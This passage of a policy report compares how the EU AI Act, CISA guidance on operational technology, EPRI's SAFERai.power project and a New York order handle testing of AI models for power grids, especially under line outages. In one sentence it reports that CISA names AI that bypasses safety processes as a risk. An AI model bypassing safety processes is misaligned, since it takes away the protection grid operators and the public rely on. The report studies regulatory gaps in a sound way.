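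Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not list faults or set a numerical limit. The provider must declare the model's accuracy and the metrics used, but it can choose those metrics. The provider of a contingency classifier could therefore report plain accuracy in the instructions, even though a program that never raises an alarm can score higher on that metric than a useful classifier.

Article 13 of the 2024 text requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the declared accuracy. For a surrogate trained only on the intact grid, the loss of a line is such a circumstance. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A maximum missed-alarm rate or failure probability would fit that wording. Setting the threshold beforehand stops a provider from relaxing it after a poor result,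 although the provider still chooses it.

For critical infrastructure, the provider normally assesses its own compliance without an outside body. A utility that builds a model for its own use counts as the provider. Providers that discover a breach must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. They must also report serious incidents, within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

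None of these high-risk requirements applies yet to the systems listed in Annex III. According to the National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the 2024 text, a system already in service on the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a model before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore avoid the requirements for years.

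Lawmakers delayed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. European standards bodies write these standards, and a company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The standards could specify how a provider should choose faults and measure robustness. But the high-risk rules also cover recruitment software and credit scoring, and a standard written for all of these uses is unlikely to include transmission line outages. The power sector would probably need its own supplement.

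European law is more specific about vehicles, which Article 15 does not cover directly because they have their own approval rules. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets out a minimum set of traffic scenarios for testing. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. The regulation therefore combines scenario tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety case and reports from vehicles in service. This sets a precedent for regulators to ask for both tests on listed events and a failure rate.

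### Guidance for industrial control systems

Cybersecurity agencies address the subject in guidance on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Nine agencies from seven countries, among them the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance is voluntary and applies to critical infrastructure generally.

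The risks that CISA and its partners name include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Cyber Compliance Watch summarises their guidance as four principles: understand the risks of AI, consider each use and its data carefully, establish governance that includes continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident response plans.

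Continuous testing suits models that are retrained or used on a changing grid, but monitoring for drift does not replace contingency tests. A surrogate trained only on the intact grid predicts poorly after an outage, even on its first day in service, and monitoring during ordinary operation would not reveal this.

Human oversight also needs its own test, as the ACAT trial showed. It offers little protection against missed alarms, because the person supervising a screening model may not know there was a decision to make.

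### EPRI's SAFERai.power

The most relevant industry project, SAFERai.power, has barely started. EPRI (2026) announced it in August to assess the operational risks of AI in the power sector. Its 28 founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, large utilities such as Duke Energy and Southern Company, and the technology companies Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The members plan to produce templates for evidence, an open-source assessment tool and a risk framework covering risk scenarios, failure modes, levels of autonomy and tiers of use. EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the project's public description, describes safeguards that become stricter as a system gains more access to equipment and the consequences of an error grow. The levels of autonomy run from systems that only advise, through supervised action and guarded autonomy, to exceptional autonomous use. This is a sensible basis for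 deciding how much testing a model needs.

For each important use, a company would keep an "AI System Risk File" covering the model's purpose, data, limitations, test results, conditions of use, monitoring and incidents, as well as the changes that require a new assessment. EPRI notes that a model's performance can drift with changes in weather, demand patterns and grid wiring. The planned test protocols include safe fallback behaviour and the conditions that trigger revalidation.

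The project separates evidence from a model's supplier from evidence about the model's use at a particular utility. This distinction matters for contingency tests because a supplier can measure a surrogate's errors on a public 118-bus grid, but only the utility has the protection settings and wiring that determine what happens on its own grid. EPRI says a product may be appropriate in principle and still be unsafe in a specific utility's environment.

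EPRI has so far published a plan but no tests. Its roadmap schedules test protocols and pilot evaluations for months 7 to 12 and version 1.0 of the framework for months 13 to 18. Counted from the August 2026 launch, those periods run from February to July 2027 and from August 2027 to January 2028. Version 1.0 could therefore arrive shortly before or after the AI Act's requirements take effect. The full toolkit is due in 2028.

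NERC's membership may help the framework spread but does not make it mandatory. Suppliers have useful knowledge of how their models fail, but they also have an interest in tests their products can pass. EPRI charges members 15,000 to 40,000 dollars a year, depending on their size, and says higher fees do not buy more influence. It also expects members to contribute about 80 hours of expert time. Whether the framework is demanding will depend on the scenarios and pass criteria, which are still to come.

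### The texts compared

| Text | Names a contingency set | Asks for a worst case or failure rate | Who tests | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | No, only errors and faults in general | Requires probabilistic thresholds, but the provider chooses them | Provider | Correction or withdrawal, incident reports, possible fines |
| CISA guidance | No | No | Owners and operators, with suppliers | Incident response, with no penalty |
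| SAFERai.power plan | Promises scenarios and failure modes | Not yet specified | Supplier and utility, separately | Fallback and reassessment, with details to come |
| New York order | No | No | No test ordered; utilities disclose their procedures | Not specified |

The AI Act is the only one of the four that imposes legal consequences when a model fails technical requirements. But a provider could satisfy much of the Act's wording with a threshold for mean error on ordinary data, unless an authority decided that the threshold didn't suit the model's purpose. SAFERai.power could give authorities a basis for that decision by establishing what competent companies in the sector normally test.

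### Local choice or a common suite

Operators have a good case for choosing their own contingencies. They know which lines share towers, how their plants respond to voltage, and what stands between a model's output and the equipment. A generic test grid would not have contained the protection settings and collector networks behind the Spanish blackout. A company that passes a published test suite may also neglect weaknesses specific to its grid.

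The usual argument for letting operators choose their own tests, that they have every reason to test well because they are responsible for failures, is only partly convincing. Customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout, and a rare failure may not occur until long after the company has collected the savings from a faster model. Smaller utilities may also lack the staff to design a test or the bargaining power to get evidence from a supplier.

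A common test suite would let buyers compare models and would make it harder for suppliers to report only favourable conditions. Even common rules for counting results would help, because two utilities that treat unsolved cases differently could report very different pass rates for the same controller on the same test.

The two approaches can be combined. A standard could set the types of event and the reporting rules, and each operator could apply them to its own grid and add its recent near misses. NERC already divides the work this way in grid planning, where TPL-001 defines the categories and planners identify the specific lines and generators. Suppliers could run the same types of event on a public grid first, so that utilities don't spend time on models that fail there. An auditor would still have to check the operator's results.

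Such a standard would also have to specify the consequences of a failed case. Banning the whole model is often unnecessary. If a surrogate is unreliable for six of 186 line outages, the operator can send those six to a conventional solver and use the surrogate for the other 180. A learned controller that fails after the loss of one line is harder to work around, because another controller has to take over while the grid is already under stress. The operator should test that handover as part of the same contingency.
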